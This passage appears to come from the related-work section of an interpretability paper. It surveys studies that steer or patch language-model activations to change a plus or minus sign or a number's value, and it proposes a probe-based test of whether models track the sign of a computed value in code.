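The closest intervention is in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, by Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026). They studied long calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one example, the wrong sign led Qwen-2.5-72B to give 323 instead of 83 for a determinant. They subtracted a "sign direction" from the residual stream just before the model wrote the wrong sign.

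On integration problems, this turned 13 of 14 wrong minus signs into plus signs in Llama-3.3-70B. In three other models, the sign changed 24 to 70% of the time, depending on the model and task. It hardly ever changed in Phi-4, although the sign was determined just as late in the network. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contribute to the sign, and the model favored the sign it wrote much more strongly. Random directions had no effect.

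This shows that the direction affects which symbol the model writes but doesn't represent which sign is right. The same intervention also made Llama replace correct minus signs, while all 72 correct plus signs that Agarwal and colleagues tested stayed the same. The sign of a variable's value is also different from the symbol in the code. In `b = 3 - 5`, b is negative, but the minus symbol only means subtraction, and it also appears in `3 - 1`, which is positive.

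Work on the size of numbers is also closely related. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) took addition problems such as 5678 + 1234 and patched in activations from a donor run where the first number was 9999. The score was the size of the change in the answer divided by the size of the change that the donor's number would cause. Because the score ignores direction, a patched answer of 2591 would get the same perfect score as the donor's sum of 11,233, since both are 4321 away from the correct sum of 6912. A high score shows that the patched activation affects the answer, but not that the model treats it as the number 9999.

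Results from arithmetic questions may not carry over to code. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a set of components that handled simple arithmetic prompts failed on word problems and code. It looks for neurons that affect the answer when the same calculation appears as symbols, as a word problem and as code. Its interventions therefore extend to programs, but they target the neurons that do the calculation, not the sign of a stored value.

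A direct test could use a program that sets `c = a * b` and then prints one word if `c < 0` and another if not. With the signs of a and b balanced, a linear probe for the sign of c would first have to exceed 75% accuracy, the most it could reach by reading only the signs of a and b. The researcher could then remove any part of the probe's direction that also encodes a or b, replace the model's activation along the remaining direction with its value from a run in which c has the opposite sign, and check whether the model predicts the other word.
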